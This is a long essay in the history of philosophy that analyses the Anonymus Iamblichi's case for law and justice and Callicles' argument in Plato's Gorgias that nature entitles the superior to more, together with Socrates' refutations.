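An unknown Greek author wrote the fullest answer to such arguments that survives from before Plato, if the usual date is right. Around 300 AD the philosopher Iamblichus copied long passages from him into an exhortation to study philosophy, without saying whose they were. The German scholar Friedrich Blass noticed in 1889 that they came from a much older work. Horky writes in *Anonymus Iamblichi, On Excellence (Peri Aretēs)* that Blass attributed them to Antiphon himself, an idea no one now accepts. Others have proposed Protagoras, Hippias, Critias, Democritus and Antisthenes. Most scholars now call the author the Anonymus Iamblichi, "Iamblichus' anonymous writer", and date him to about 400 BC, though two Italian editors have argued for the middle of the fourth century.

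He argues against people who think that the power to take more than one's share is virtue and that obeying the laws is cowardice. He calls this the worst of ideas and the source of both wickedness and harm. Wolfsdorf's *The Anonymus Iamblichi* translates all of the surviving text, and the main argument runs as follows.

1. Human beings are by nature unable to live alone.
2. Necessity therefore drove them together, and they worked out their whole way of life and the tools for it.
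3. They cannot live together without law, because they would suffer even more that way than by living alone.
4. So, because of these necessities, law and justice rule as kings among human beings, and nothing could remove them, since nature has bound them firmly to us.

Horky (2021), in *Law and Justice among the Socratics*, notes that the anonymous author states the premises as a series of "ifs" and never tries to prove them. They are plausible enough, and they bear directly on Antiphon's contrast between law and nature. Antiphon had reasoned that because people agreed on their laws, law is foreign to nature. The anonymous author can accept the agreement and deny the inference. Greek and Persian are conventions, but the fact that human beings speak is not. Similarly, each city may invent its own laws, while the need for laws of some kind comes from human nature.

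Anderson considers this a better history than the ones it was meant to answer, because it explains why people came together, whereas the Sisyphus fragment begins with people who already live side by side and hurt one another. He also notes that the argument supports having laws but not any particular law. In Aristophanes' *Clouds*, Pheidippides beats his father and defends himself by saying that a man like himself made up the law against it, so he may as well make up a new one. The anonymous author could tell him that a city needs laws, but not that it needs a law against beating one's father.

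Anderson also finds a small mistake in the logic. The author shows at most that law and justice can save people from chaos, but his conclusion requires that nothing else could. A ruler with enough soldiers might keep the peace by fear alone. The author would call such a city lawless, but its inhabitants might still prefer it to the wilderness.

The argument has a larger gap as an answer to Antiphon. Everyone would suffer if law collapsed, but that does not show that a person suffers from breaking it once. A lone embezzler in a law-abiding city keeps the money and still enjoys the advantages of living there, which the author describes in some detail. People trust one another, so money circulates and even a small amount goes a long way. The rich are safe from plots and help the poor. Citizens can spend their time on their own affairs instead of politics, and they sleep without fear. In a lawless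 city, people hoard their money, plot against one another, and fall more easily into foreign and civil war. Anderson compares these lists with Hesiod's just and unjust cities, except that a city's fortunes now depend on trust instead of Zeus.

### The man of adamant

The anonymous author then imagines a man who is, in Wolfsdorf's translation, "unharmable in his flesh, both immune to sickness and suffering", with a body and soul of adamant, the hardest substance the Greeks could imagine. The author rejects the view that such a man could safely live by taking more than his share because nobody could punish him for disobeying the law. Even if he existed, which the author thinks is impossible, he would be safe only if he used his strength to support law and justice. Otherwise everyone else would become his enemy out of respect for the law, and their numbers would overcome him by skill or by force.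 The author concludes that even power depends on law and justice for its survival.

Anderson argues that the author did not invent the man of adamant. A defender of justice would have no reason to bring up a fantastic example of successful injustice unless an opponent had already used it. That opponent was probably not Antiphon, who stressed how alike people are. Rachel Barney has suggested to Anderson that it was whoever inspired Plato's Callicles, if anyone did, but nobody knows who that might have been.

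The reply has not impressed many readers. Sørensen (2021), in *On the Political Outlook of the 'Anonymus Iamblichi' (Diels–Kranz 89)*, calls it "less than compelling" and repeats an objection that he credits to the historian Ryan Balot, among others. The man was supposed to be invincible, so it is hard to see what a crowd could do to him.

The objection is slightly weaker than it sounds, because a man can be defeated without being hurt. In Greek myth, no weapon could pierce the skin of the warrior Caeneus, so the centaurs hammered him into the ground with tree trunks. A crowd could try to trap the man of adamant, chain him up while he slept, or refuse to make or bring him anything. The author may have had such methods in mind when he mentioned skill as well as force, but he gives no details. An opponent could also keep making the man stronger, adding that he never sleeps and breaks any chain,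 until the crowd had no way to defeat him. The author would then have to fall back on his remark that no such man could exist.

That remark is true of individuals, and it helps his argument more than the thought experiment does. If even a man of adamant would lose, then an ordinary criminal, who can be wounded, has no hope of defying a united city. Sørensen argues that the author was a rich Athenian who wanted to be left alone with his property and who accepted democracy while resenting how it treated people like him. Yet his reply trusts the common people to be the ultimate guardians of the law. Plato's Socrates also tells Callicles that the many are stronger than one man, but for a different purpose.

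### Crimes that nobody sees

Anderson's main criticism is that the reply covers only injustice that people can see. The citizens can unite against the man of adamant only if they know what he has done. The reply does not address the man Antiphon had in mind, who takes more than his share in secret. Antiphon's lawbreaker would agree that defying a whole city is madness, so he behaves well in front of witnesses.

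Anderson allows that the reply still has some value. It answers those Greeks who talked as if a clever or powerful man could break the law openly. A secret thief may also hesitate if he knows that the whole city will turn on him if he ever makes a mistake. That gives him a reason to be very careful, and it may give a nervous man a reason to be honest, but it gives no such reason to someone who is confident of escaping notice.

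The anonymous author comes closer to addressing the secret wrongdoer when he discusses reputation. Everyone dies, he argues, and a long life only brings old age, so it is stupid to accept disgrace to live longer when one could leave a name that lasts for ever. One wins such a name by being useful to as many people as possible, which he thinks means supporting the laws and justice, because they hold cities together. He rejects giving away money as a way to do this, because a man who does so will either run out or do wrong to get more.

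He also thinks this kind of reputation is very hard to fake. People dislike praising others, and they suspect that anyone who rises quickly is setting a trap for them. A student can learn to speak as well as his teacher in a short time, but goodness consists of many actions over many years, and only a man who has practised it since his youth will overcome other people's envy.

This is a fair warning to a hypocrite whose whole life is a pretence. It does not apply to a man who serves his city faithfully for forty years, robs one orphan in his care, and is never found out, because his fellow citizens will admire him for things he really did. The argument also assumes that lasting fame is worth more than wealth and pleasure. As Anderson points out, the author never defends this assumption, and people who want to take more than their share are the least likely to accept it.

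### If the many are not stronger

Even against open injustice, the reply depends on the many having the power to overcome anyone who breaks the law, and using it. Besides numbers, they must care enough about the law to run risks for it, and each of them has to believe that the others will come too, since the first few to attack a man of adamant will probably die. They also need some way of beating him.

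The author himself describes how this can fail in the last passage that Iamblichus copied, which explains where tyrants come from. A man who wanted to take law and justice away from a whole people would have to be made of adamant, he says, and real tyrants are made of flesh. So a tyrant can take power only when the people have already given up law and justice themselves, and anyone who thinks he simply forced his way in is a fool. This is shrewd, because a tyrant's strength lies mostly in the people who obey him. It also means that the protection described in the reply disappears when a city is corrupt or divided. An ambitious man of flesh then has less to fear than the man of adamant would have in a city that respected its laws. He can also bring about this situation himself, by bribing some citizens and setting the others against one another. The premise is weaker still between cities,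 as the fate of Melos shows.

Suppose the premise is false and someone exists whom no combination of people could stop. The anonymous author's only reason for telling him to side with the law was that he would not last, and that reason no longer holds. Most of the advantages of a law-abiding city also mean little to him. He does not need trust to protect his property, and he already sleeps without fear. He might want people to honour his memory, but he might not care. Hesiod, Antiphon and the anonymous author all judge justice by whether it benefits the just person. On the reasons they offer, this man would usually do better to be unjust, and the anonymous author has no answer left to that prudential claim.

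The normative claim does not follow. The author's prediction that the many would win was not evidence that they were in the right. If he had thought that winning made them right, he would have accepted that might makes right and disagreed only about who was strong. So if the prediction is false, the man of adamant gets his way, but he does not gain a right to it. Everyone else would still be unable to live alone or without law, and would have the same reasons to deal justly with one another. They would also have good reason to stop anybody from becoming that strong while they still could.

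## Callicles: nature makes it just for the superior to have more

A man of adamant who could defeat everyone else would get his way, and Callicles, unlike Antiphon and the anonymous author, would have said that he had a right to it. In the *Gorgias*, Callicles is a well-born Athenian at the start of a political career, and the orator Gorgias is staying at his house. Hobbs (1998), in *Callicles (late 5th century BC)*, puts the dramatic date between 430 and 405 BC. By the time Callicles joins the argument, Socrates has defeated Gorgias and Gorgias' pupil Polus, and Callicles thinks Socrates cheated.

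### The charge against Socrates

Polus had said that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, but that suffering it is worse for the person concerned. Socrates tried to show that Polus could not believe both. Roberts sets out the argument in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias*. In outline, it runs as follows.

1. One thing is more shameful than another if, and only if, it is more painful or worse.
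2. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
3. So doing wrong is either more painful or worse than suffering it.
4. It is not more painful.
5. So it is worse.

Callicles objects that "shameful" changes its meaning between the first two steps. Polus meant that doing wrong is more shameful by convention (*nomos*), but Socrates went on as if he had meant by nature (*phusis*). If the two senses are kept separate, the third step doesn't follow. Callicles says that by nature whatever is worse is also more shameful, so suffering wrong, which is worse than doing it, is also more shameful. He adds that only a slave puts up with being wronged, and that a man who cannot protect himself or the people he cares about would be better off dead.

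Roberts considers this objection powerful, given its assumptions. But he agrees with James Doyle that Callicles reads too much into Polus, who had shown no sign of opposing nature to convention. The main assumption is that doing wrong is not shameful by nature. To defend this, Callicles has to explain why most people think doing wrong is shameful, and what is just by nature instead.

### Laws made by the weak

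His explanation is that the weak, who are the majority, make the laws and assign praise and blame to their own advantage. They fear stronger people who could get more than they have, so they tell these people that taking more is shameful and that injustice consists in doing so. They are happy with an equal share because they are inferior.

Callicles' account is a version of the debunking claim, in which the many use talk of justice to restrain the few. It fits democratic Athens better than a monarchy, whereas Thrasymachus will say that the laws serve whoever rules in every city. Callicles' account is less convincing as a history of Greek justice, because Hesiod condemned greed and crooked verdicts long before any city was a democracy. But Hesiod complained about lords more powerful than he was, so Callicles could count him among the weak.

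Even if the explanation is true, it does not show that the rule against taking more is bad. The first people to forbid the poisoning of wells were presumably afraid for their own water, but that does not make their rule a bad one. Callicles also cannot blame the weak simply for pursuing their own advantage, because he wants the strong to do the same. He needs other evidence that the strong are entitled to more, and he looks for it in nature.

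### Lions, cities and kings

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles argues that nature shows "it is right for the better to have advantage of the worse" (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925). He sees this among the other animals and among whole cities and peoples, where the stronger rule the weaker and have more. His examples are Xerxes' march against Greece and that of his father, Darius, against Scythia. He says both kings followed the nature of what is just and the law of nature, though perhaps not the law that people make.

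Callicles says that we take the best and strongest among us while they are young, like lion cubs, and enslave them with spells and incantations, telling them that equal shares are fair and just. But if a man with a strong enough nature appears, he will shake this off and trample on our writings, charms and unnatural laws. Then "our slave rises in revolt and shows himself our master", and natural justice shines out in full. Callicles says "we" throughout, as if he were one of those doing the taming, and he does not name anyone who has broken free.

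The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a simple and logically valid argument under the ranting.

1. By observing nature, we can find out what is just by nature.
2. The places to observe nature are those where moral conventions have no hold, namely among animals and between states.
3. In those places, the strong dominate and exploit the weak.
4. So it is just by nature for the strong to rule the weak and have more than they do.

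All three premises are doubtful. The second is wrong about states, because Greek cities swore oaths to keep their treaties and gave heralds safe passage. Callicles could reply that strong cities ignored these conventions when it suited them, but people inside cities break the law too. It is also unclear why someone studying human nature should ignore ordinary human life. The anonymous author argued that people cannot survive alone, or together without law. If he was right, someone who studies only lions and empires leaves out the law-governed communities in which people naturally live.

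The third premise depends on which animals one chooses. Bees work together and wolves hunt in packs. Callicles wants a man to master his own kind, but a lion that eats a deer neither rules it nor belongs to the same species. Bulls that fight for control of a herd would be a better example. Hesiod had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the same animals.

Callicles' examples of natural justice among states are two invasions that failed. Darius invaded Scythia in about 513 BC, but the Scythians kept retreating until he had to turn back. Xerxes invaded Greece in 480 BC, lost a great sea battle at Salamis and went home, and the Greeks defeated the army he left behind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is unclear why these expeditions should count as the strong exercising natural justice. If victory shows who is stronger, the two kings were attacking their superiors,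 and natural justice gave them no right to do that. If it does not, Callicles needs some test of superiority other than success in war. Perhaps he meant only that great kings behave as though they were entitled to whatever they can take. Even so, the Greek cities of Asia would have been a better example, because Persia had conquered them. It is also strange for an Athenian to defend Xerxes' right to invade, since Xerxes burned Athens.

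### From "is" to "ought"

Modern readers will probably object most to the first premise. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume is famous for the principle that we cannot infer what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. Observing lions and kings can show Callicles what they do, but not whether they should do it. Knoll (2021), in *Sophistic Criticisms of the Rule of Law*, finds the same fallacy in Callicles' later claim that a life of satisfying one's appetites is good because it is natural.

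One reply is that nearly all ancient moral philosophers argued from nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Plato, Aristotle, the Epicureans and the Stoics. The Epicureans supported their view that pleasure is good by observing that newborn animals seek it. Socrates accordingly tells Callicles in the *Gorgias* that he has misunderstood nature, and that he should consider the order of the whole cosmos instead of predatory animals. He never objects to looking for justice in nature.

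This reply explains why Socrates does not raise Hume's objection, but it does not answer it, and a reader who accepts Hume's principle can reject both men's arguments. Callicles' argument from nature also differs from Aristotle's. Aristotle begins with an idea of what is good for the thing he is studying, and asks what a human being needs to live well, much as a farmer might ask what an olive tree needs. Callicles mostly reports what the strong do, which does not show that they ought to do it, just as the fact that blight is natural does not show that olive trees ought to have it.

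Callicles needs a premise such as "whatever happens where there are no conventions is just" to reach his conclusion. He comes much closer to stating it than the envoys at Melos did, which makes his position clearer than theirs. But he gives no reason to believe it.

### A law that people can break

Callicles began by opposing law to nature, so his phrase "law of nature" must have sounded like a contradiction. Lamb comments in a footnote to his edition of Plato's *Gorgias* (1925) that Callicles is boldly stretching *nomos* from man-made law to any general rule or principle. The blog post *greek of week nomos and physis pt 3* (2007) identifies Callicles' use of the phrase as the first, and warns against confusing it with the natural law of the later Stoics or the laws of modern science.

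The envoys at Melos had come close to the same phrase when they attributed the rule of the strong to a necessity of nature and called it a *nomos*. Knoll quotes their words as expressing thoughts similar to those of Callicles. Crawley's translation of Thucydides makes the resemblance look closer than it is in the Greek.

The envoys at Melos say that everyone with power always rules, which is a law nobody can break. Callicles is angry because the Athenians break his law of nature every day, by taming their best men and giving them only equal shares. Under the envoys' law he would have nothing to complain of, since the majority in Athens has the power to rule and uses it, as anyone else would. The envoys treat the rule of the strong as a compulsion, which at most excuses the people who act under it, while Callicles treats it as a standard of right by which he can condemn a city.

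### Pindar and the cattle of Geryon

Callicles cites Pindar (518–c. 440 BC), a lyric poet who wrote for rich and powerful patrons, in support. Gagarin and Woodruff (1995), in *Pindar*, translate the opening of the poem as "Custom (nomos), king of all, of mortals and immortals". Pindar goes on to say that this king justifies what is most violent, and gives the example of Heracles, who drove off Geryon's cattle without paying for them. Callicles admits that he does not know the poem well, but he takes it to mean that cattle and all the other possessions of inferior and weaker people belong by natural right to the superior and stronger.

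Callicles is making a claim about ownership, which puts other people under an obligation. If the cattle already belonged to Heracles, Geryon wronged him by trying to keep them. Callicles therefore makes the full normative claim that it is just for the superior to have more, which the envoys at Melos did not make.

Callicles reads *nomos* in Pindar's poem as the law of nature, as Stefou (2015) observes in *ΝΟΜΟΣ Ο ΠAΝΤΩΝ ΒΑΣΙΛΕΥΣ*, but Pindar may not have meant this. Stefou reviews a long dispute over the word, which some scholars identify with fate, others with the will of Zeus and others with custom. Gagarin and Woodruff think Pindar's point is that the traditional glory of Heracles' labours makes his violence just. Herodotus, who quotes the line after his story of the Greek and Indian burials, also took it to be about custom. If this reading is right, Pindar says that convention can make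 violence just, whereas Callicles has been arguing that convention has no such authority.

Callicles also leaves out the line about Heracles driving the cattle to the courtyard of Eurystheus, the king who had ordered him to fetch them and who in the myth is much the lesser man. Heracles is an odd model for natural justice because he steals on an inferior's orders and gives him the cattle.

Some scholars think that Plato made Callicles misquote the poem as well, to cast doubt on his theory. In the best manuscripts of the *Gorgias*, two Greek words have exchanged their beginnings, so that the law does violence to what is most just instead of making the most violent deed just. Stefou agrees with the majority that a copyist mixed up the words, but he finds a different irony in the line. The verb for "make just" can also mean "punish", so Plato could be hinting that true law punishes violent deeds,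 including those of Heracles. However, Socrates does not take up this second meaning when he mentions Pindar again a few pages later.

### Who the superior are

Callicles spends the rest of his speech urging Socrates to give up philosophy. He thinks it suits the young, but a grown man who keeps at it will spend his life whispering in a corner with three or four boys. If someone dragged him off to prison on a false charge, he would not know what to say. Socrates thanks him for his frankness and asks who exactly the superior are.

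Callicles first answers that "superior", "better" and "stronger" mean the same thing. Socrates points out that the many are stronger than any one man. Callicles replies that he never meant physical strength, and that something does not become law because a pack of slaves got together and said it. He means people who are wiser. Socrates asks whether the best weaver should then have the biggest coat, and the best shoemaker the largest shoes. Callicles, now annoyed, says he is talking about men who understand public affairs and are brave enough to carry out their plans without going soft. These men should rule, and it is just for them to have more than the people they rule.

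Strictly speaking, this is no longer the doctrine that might makes right. Knoll argues that Callicles defends a natural right of the better, not the "natural right of the stronger" that scholars usually attribute to him. That does seem to be Callicles' considered view, since he would give a strong but foolish person no claim to more.

However, the correction weakens his argument from nature. Animals do not understand public affairs, and Xerxes inherited his throne, so neither example shows intelligent and brave men taking from stupid and cowardly ones. At most, the examples show the strong taking from the weak, which supports a right of the stronger, if any right at all, rather than the right of the better that Callicles wants.

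### Letting the appetites grow

Socrates asks whether these rulers also rule themselves, by controlling their pleasures and desires. Callicles replies that only simpletons do that, because nobody can be happy while he is a slave to anyone. To live rightly, he says, a man should let his appetites grow as large as possible and have the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. Most people cannot do this and are ashamed of their weakness, so they hide it by calling excess disgraceful and praising temperance and justice.

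Callicles thinks that nothing could be worse than temperance and justice for a king's son, or for a man able to win absolute power for himself. Such a man could enjoy everything without interference, yet by practising these virtues he would make the law and the talk of the majority his master. He could not even give his friends more than his enemies in a city he ruled. Callicles says that virtue and happiness consist in luxury, excess and freedom, as long as a man has the force to back them up. He dismisses everything else as nonsense that people have agreed on against nature.

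Callicles now makes a prudential claim as well as a normative one, since he says the superior man is both happier for taking more and entitled to it. Antiphon made the prudential claim for anyone acting without witnesses, whereas Callicles makes it only for the few who can act openly. He also gives a new account of why the many moralise, which is that they are ashamed of what they cannot do, where earlier he said they were afraid of losing what they had. Both motives could exist together, and Callicles probably needs shame to explain why the many praise temperance, since a rich man's drinking need not take anything from his neighbours.

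Callicles never makes clear what the superior should have more of, though Socrates will press him hard on it. He dismisses food, drink and clothes when Socrates suggests them. Knoll thinks he means wealth, power and honour, together with the pleasure they bring. He considers Callicles a radical hedonist, someone who thinks a good life consists in as much pleasure as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Callicles himself is unclear about this, and that the boldness and extravagance of pursuing pleasure on a grand scale attract him more than the pleasure does.

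Callicles also uses the word "just" in a peculiar way. He says it is just by nature for the superior man to have more, but he does not credit that man with the virtue of justice for living by this principle. He lists justice among the things that would make such a man wretched, so the superior man does not need to be just himself. Callicles expects him to favour his friends, and mentions no other duty.

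### A radical, an aristocrat or a democrat

Socrates tells Callicles that he is saying openly what other people think but are unwilling to say. If Socrates is serious, the thought was hardly new. Yet readers often take Callicles for a radical who turned the new ideas of the sophists against all morality. He does use their contrast between nature and convention, and he dismisses the laws of his city as spells.

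The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this reading somewhat misleading, because Callicles uses the fashionable contrast for a very old purpose. Courage and practical intelligence are the virtues of Homer's warriors, and in Homer's world the day's best fighter deserves the best cut of meat that night. But Callicles keeps only part of that tradition. In the *Iliad*, the Lycian leader Sarpedon tells his friend Glaucus that they must stand in the front rank in battle because their people give them the best seats, meat and land. Callicles' superior men are brave too, but he never says that they owe anything to the people who have less.

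Knoll reads Callicles as an aristocratic critic of democracy. On this reading, the weak majority who make the laws are the ordinary citizens of Athens, who want equal shares, while a gifted few want privileges. This brings Callicles closer to Plato than most readers assume, since Plato also wanted the best to rule, though for the common good, whereas Callicles wanted them to rule for their own advantage. McCornack, in *Socratic Callicles, Calliclean Socrates*, goes further, arguing that Callicles and Socrates share an elite critique of Athenian democracy. He compares their language with that of a hostile treatise on the Athenian constitution by an unknown author scholars call Pseudo-Xenophon.

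In *Cooperation and the Search for Truth*, Irwin (2024) disagrees, and uses evidence from Thucydides to argue that Callicles holds the views of an enlightened supporter of democracy as Pericles led it. Socrates does tease Callicles for being in love with the Athenian people and for changing his mind whenever the assembly disagrees with him. Knoll thinks that such passages are partly ironic and prove little.

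Callicles may have courted the assembly only to advance his career. An ambitious man in a democracy had to please the assembly whatever he thought of it, and contempt for the majority runs through everything Callicles says about justice. Balot (2024), in *Freedom, Pleonexia, and Persuasion in Plato's Gorgias*, offers an explanation that fits both the courting and the contempt. He sees Callicles as an unwitting product of Athens' imperial culture, who inherited from it a conflict between the desire for material satisfaction and the desire for honour. Athenian democrats and aristocrats had both grown up in a city that took tribute from weaker ones, and Callicles wanted one man to be able to treat Athens the same way.

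Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) is the best-known modern attack on conventional morality, and Knoll considers Callicles a model for its views. Both men praise great individuals, despise the masses, and argue that people praise the usual virtues out of weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Nietzsche's immense admiration for the sophists is hard to understand unless he was thinking mainly of Callicles, who himself despised the sophists.

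## Socrates' refutation of Callicles in the Gorgias

Socrates answers Callicles mostly by questioning him, getting him to agree to several statements and then showing that they cannot all be true. As Roberts points out, this method by itself seems to show only that a man's beliefs are inconsistent, and leaves him to choose which one to give up. Callicles makes this choice twice, giving up first the claim that the stronger are always the better and later the claim that every pleasure is good. How much the arguments achieve depends on what he can give up while still holding that nature entitles superior men to more.

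### The many against the one

The anonymous author had predicted that the many would defeat a man of adamant. Socrates also begins with the strength of the many, but asks what that strength would imply about justice if Callicles were right. His argument starts from Callicles' first answer about who the superior are, and runs as follows.

1. The stronger are the superior and the better.
2. The many are by nature stronger than one man, and they make the laws that hold him in check.
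3. So the laws of the many are the laws of the better, and are fair by nature.
4. The many think that equal shares are just, and that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
5. So both of these things are true by nature as well as by convention.

Callicles cannot easily deny the second premise, because he himself complains that the many restrain gifted men. He gives up the first premise instead. Socrates had hoped to rescue his earlier argument against Polus by showing that doing wrong is shameful by nature. Roberts concludes that this direct attempt fails, since Callicles can say that Socrates has misunderstood him.

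The argument works much better against the doctrine that might makes right. Anyone who believes that strength gives a right to rule must say that the Athenian people have this right as long as they can hold ambitious men down. If one of these men breaks free and seizes the city, the right passes to him, and it passes back if the people overthrow him. This position is consistent, but nobody can use it to criticise a government in power. Callicles wants to say that the many wrong the gifted man even while they successfully tame him. This requires a kind of superiority that a man can have even when others overpower him.

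### More of what?

Once Callicles has redefined the better as the wiser, Socrates asks what their wisdom entitles them to. He imagines a group, some strong and some weak, who share a stock of food and drink. One of them is a doctor, who knows more about food than the others and so, on Callicles' account, is their superior in this matter. Socrates asks whether the doctor should get the largest ration. He suggests that the doctor should be in charge of sharing out the food but should not take extra for himself, and that if he is the weakest person there, he should get the least.

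Callicles calls the example of the doctor drivel, but it separates a claim to decide who gets what from a claim to get more. The doctor's knowledge supports only the first claim. The group will eat better if he decides, but knowing what food does to bodies does not make his own body need more of it. Callicles' final answer, that wise and brave men should both rule and have more, simply adds the second claim to the first.

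Callicles could try to explain why men who are fit to rule should also have more than others. He might say that a city owes its rulers a reward, but the reward would then depend on how well they served the city, and Callicles sets no such condition. He might instead say that superior men should have more because they can do more with it. Socrates' own example of a farmer fits this reply, since the farmer who knows the land best should perhaps have the most seed. But a farmer who ate the seed would lose this claim to it, and Callicles wants his rulers to enjoy what they take.

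Socrates complains that Callicles keeps changing his answer. After Socrates asks whether the superior men rule themselves, the two argue mostly about pleasure and self-control instead of justice. Klosko (1984), in *The Refutation of Callicles in Plato's Gorgias*, considers the connection between these topics and justice arbitrary, since a man can want to rule others without wanting to indulge every appetite. Klosko sees glaring weaknesses in Callicles' position and asks whether Plato put them there on purpose.

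Roberts finds a closer connection. In his view, Callicles thinks it good to do injustice because a man who satisfies all his ever-growing appetites will take more than his share. If Socrates can show that this life is bad, he removes Callicles' reason for saying that suffering wrong is worse than doing it. This explains well why Socrates changes the subject. But removing that reason would not prove that doing wrong is worse, and Socrates would still need an argument that doing wrong is shameful by nature.

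### The leaking jars

Socrates first tries to change Callicles' mind with two images. The first, which he says he heard from a wise man, compares the part of a foolish person's soul where the desires are to a leaky jar, and in Hades such people carry water to the jar in a sieve. Socrates admits that this is nearly absurd. In the second, two men each fill many jars with wine, honey, milk and other things that are scarce and hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so he can stop worrying about them once they are full. The other's are cracked, so he has to keep filling them day and night or suffer extreme distress.

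Callicles is not persuaded. He says the man with full jars no longer feels any pleasure and lives like a stone, and that a pleasant life consists of having as much as possible flow in. Socrates answers that much must then flow out too, and that Callicles is describing the life of a plover, a bird that supposedly excreted as fast as it ate.

Socrates' image of the jars begs the question as an argument. The man with sound jars is better off only if contentment is better than enjoyment, which Callicles denies. The story also makes the wine and honey scarce, whereas the tyrant Callicles admires can have them brought to him. Still, the image exposes a difficulty for Callicles, who began by saying that nobody can be happy while he is a slave to anyone. The man with the cracked jars cannot stop work for a single night. Callicles could reply that serving one's own appetites is not slavery. But he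 also wants those appetites to grow as large as possible, so what is enough for his tyrant this year will not be enough next year.

Socrates then asks whether a man with an itch could live happily if he spent his life scratching it as much as he liked, and Callicles says that he could. Socrates next asks about the life of a catamite, a youth who makes himself constantly available to men for sex, a life Athenians considered disgraceful. Callicles asks whether Socrates is not ashamed to bring up such things. But Callicles would contradict himself if he admitted that some pleasures are bad, so he says that pleasure and the good are the same. Socrates warns him that he is no longer saying what he thinks, but Callicles insists that he is.

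### Cowards who enjoy themselves

Socrates attacks this identification of pleasure with the good in two ways. He first argues that faring well and faring badly are opposites, like health and sickness. A man's eyes are never healthy and diseased at the same time, and he does not lose health and disease together. But a thirsty man who drinks feels the pain of thirst and the pleasure of drinking at the same time, and both stop when he has had enough. So pleasure and pain cannot be the same as good and bad. Callicles says he cannot follow such subtleties, and Gorgias has to persuade him to go on.

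Seregin (2015), in *Two Arguments against Hedonism in Plato's Gorgias*, thinks this argument fails. Socrates infers that good and bad exclude each other because they are opposites. But pleasure and pain are opposites too, and he treated them as such with Polus. If opposites always exclude each other, the thirsty man cannot feel both pleasure and pain. If they do not, good and bad may also be able to coexist. A hedonist could say that while the man drinks, he is well off in one way and badly off in another, which seems a natural description.

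The second argument is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it simple and elegant, and sets it out roughly as follows.

1. Pleasure is the good.
2. Good people are good because good things are present in them.
3. Good people are the intelligent and brave ones.
4. Foolish and cowardly people sometimes feel as much pleasure as intelligent and brave ones, or more.
5. So bad people are sometimes as good as good people, or better.

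To support the fourth premise, Socrates asks Callicles about war. Suppose a brave soldier and a coward watch the enemy withdraw. Both are delighted, and the coward may well be more delighted because he was more frightened. If pleasure is the good, and the presence of good things makes a man good, then at that moment the coward is the better man. But Callicles has said that brave men are better.

This argument does not refute either Callicles' hedonism or his admiration for courage on its own. A hedonist with no special respect for courage can say that the coward enjoys himself more than the brave man and is therefore better off. An admirer of courage who cares little for pleasure can say that the coward's relief is pleasant but worthless. Callicles, however, needs both views. He needs pleasure to explain what superior men should have more of and why self-control would make them wretched,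 and he needs courage and intelligence to explain why these men in particular should have more of it, since cowards and fools can enjoy things just as much.

Callicles replies that he, like everyone, thinks some pleasures are better than others, and that he made his earlier concessions in jest. Socrates protests that Callicles is treating him like a child, but accepts the new answer and builds on it. Callicles agrees that the good pleasures are the beneficial ones, that people should do everything for the sake of the good, and that it takes expertise to tell good pleasures from bad. He can therefore no longer hold that the best life consists in satisfying every appetite as it comes, because living well also requires knowing which appetites to satisfy.

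Callicles could have defended himself better by attacking the second premise. As Seregin explains, that premise takes "good" to mean whatever makes its possessor good, just as sharpness makes a knife good. Socrates believes this, but a hedonist can use "good" to mean whatever makes a person feel good, and deny that it improves anyone's character. Seregin therefore considers the argument formally valid but does not think a consistent hedonist has to accept its conclusion.

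If Callicles took this way out, he would still have to say what makes the brave man better. He might say that courage and intelligence are good as means to pleasure over a lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this implausible, since cowards had a good chance of outliving brave men in the constant wars of the Greek cities, and out of character for Callicles, who admires superior men for what they are. However, Callicles gives this reading some support when he says that a man needs courage and intelligence to keep his large appetites satisfied.

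The greater difficulty with this reply is that being able to get something does not give a person a right to it. A burglar's skill with locks helps him take other people's silver but does not make the silver his. If courage is only a skill at getting pleasure, it explains how superior men come to have more, but not why it is just for them to have more.

### What a tyrant wants

When Callicles agrees that people should do everything for the sake of the good, Socrates reminds him that Polus had agreed to this in an argument about power, which also bears on the tyrants Callicles admires. Polus had said that orators are as powerful as tyrants, because they can kill, rob or banish anyone they like. Socrates replied that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone in their cities, because they do what they think best but almost nothing they want.

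Polus finds this outrageous. Brown and Shaw show in *Socrates and Coherent Desire* that he has nevertheless committed himself to four claims that cannot all be true.

1. Power is the ability to do what one wants.
2. Doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best.
3. Doing what one thinks best without intelligence is bad for the person who does it.
4. Power is good for the person who has it.

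The first two claims imply that a fool who can do whatever he thinks best is powerful. The third implies that this ability harms him, and the fourth implies that it cannot. Socrates gives up the second claim. He says that people who take painful medicine want health, not the pain, and that merchants want wealth, not the dangers of the voyage. Killing and banishing, like sailing, are neither good nor bad in themselves, and people do them for some good they expect. If the result is bad for them, they have done what they thought best but not what they wanted.

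Suppose that a tyrant who wants to be safe suspects the captain of his guard of plotting against him and has the man killed. But the captain was loyal, and the guards, who were devoted to the captain, murder the tyrant. The tyrant's freedom to kill anyone in the city ruined him, since a weaker man with the same suspicion could not have acted on it. Because he could not tell a loyal captain from a disloyal one, his other powers were no use to him. Socrates makes a similar point with a man who hides a dagger under his arm in a crowded marketplace and boasts that he can kill whomever he likes. Polus agrees that this is not great power, because the man is bound to be punished.

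Socrates' claim that the tyrant did not want the captain dead may seem odd, since the tyrant gave the order. *Gorgias 466a4–468e5* (2020) connects Gerasimos Santas and George Nakhnikian with the view that people desire whatever they believe to be good, whether or not it is. On that view, the tyrant did want the death. Chafets proposes instead that when we act on a desire, we want its object only on the condition that it is good. The tyrant therefore wanted the captain dead only if the death was good, and it was not. He would probably say something similar himself if he learned this in time, so Socrates' use of "want" is less strange than it sounds.

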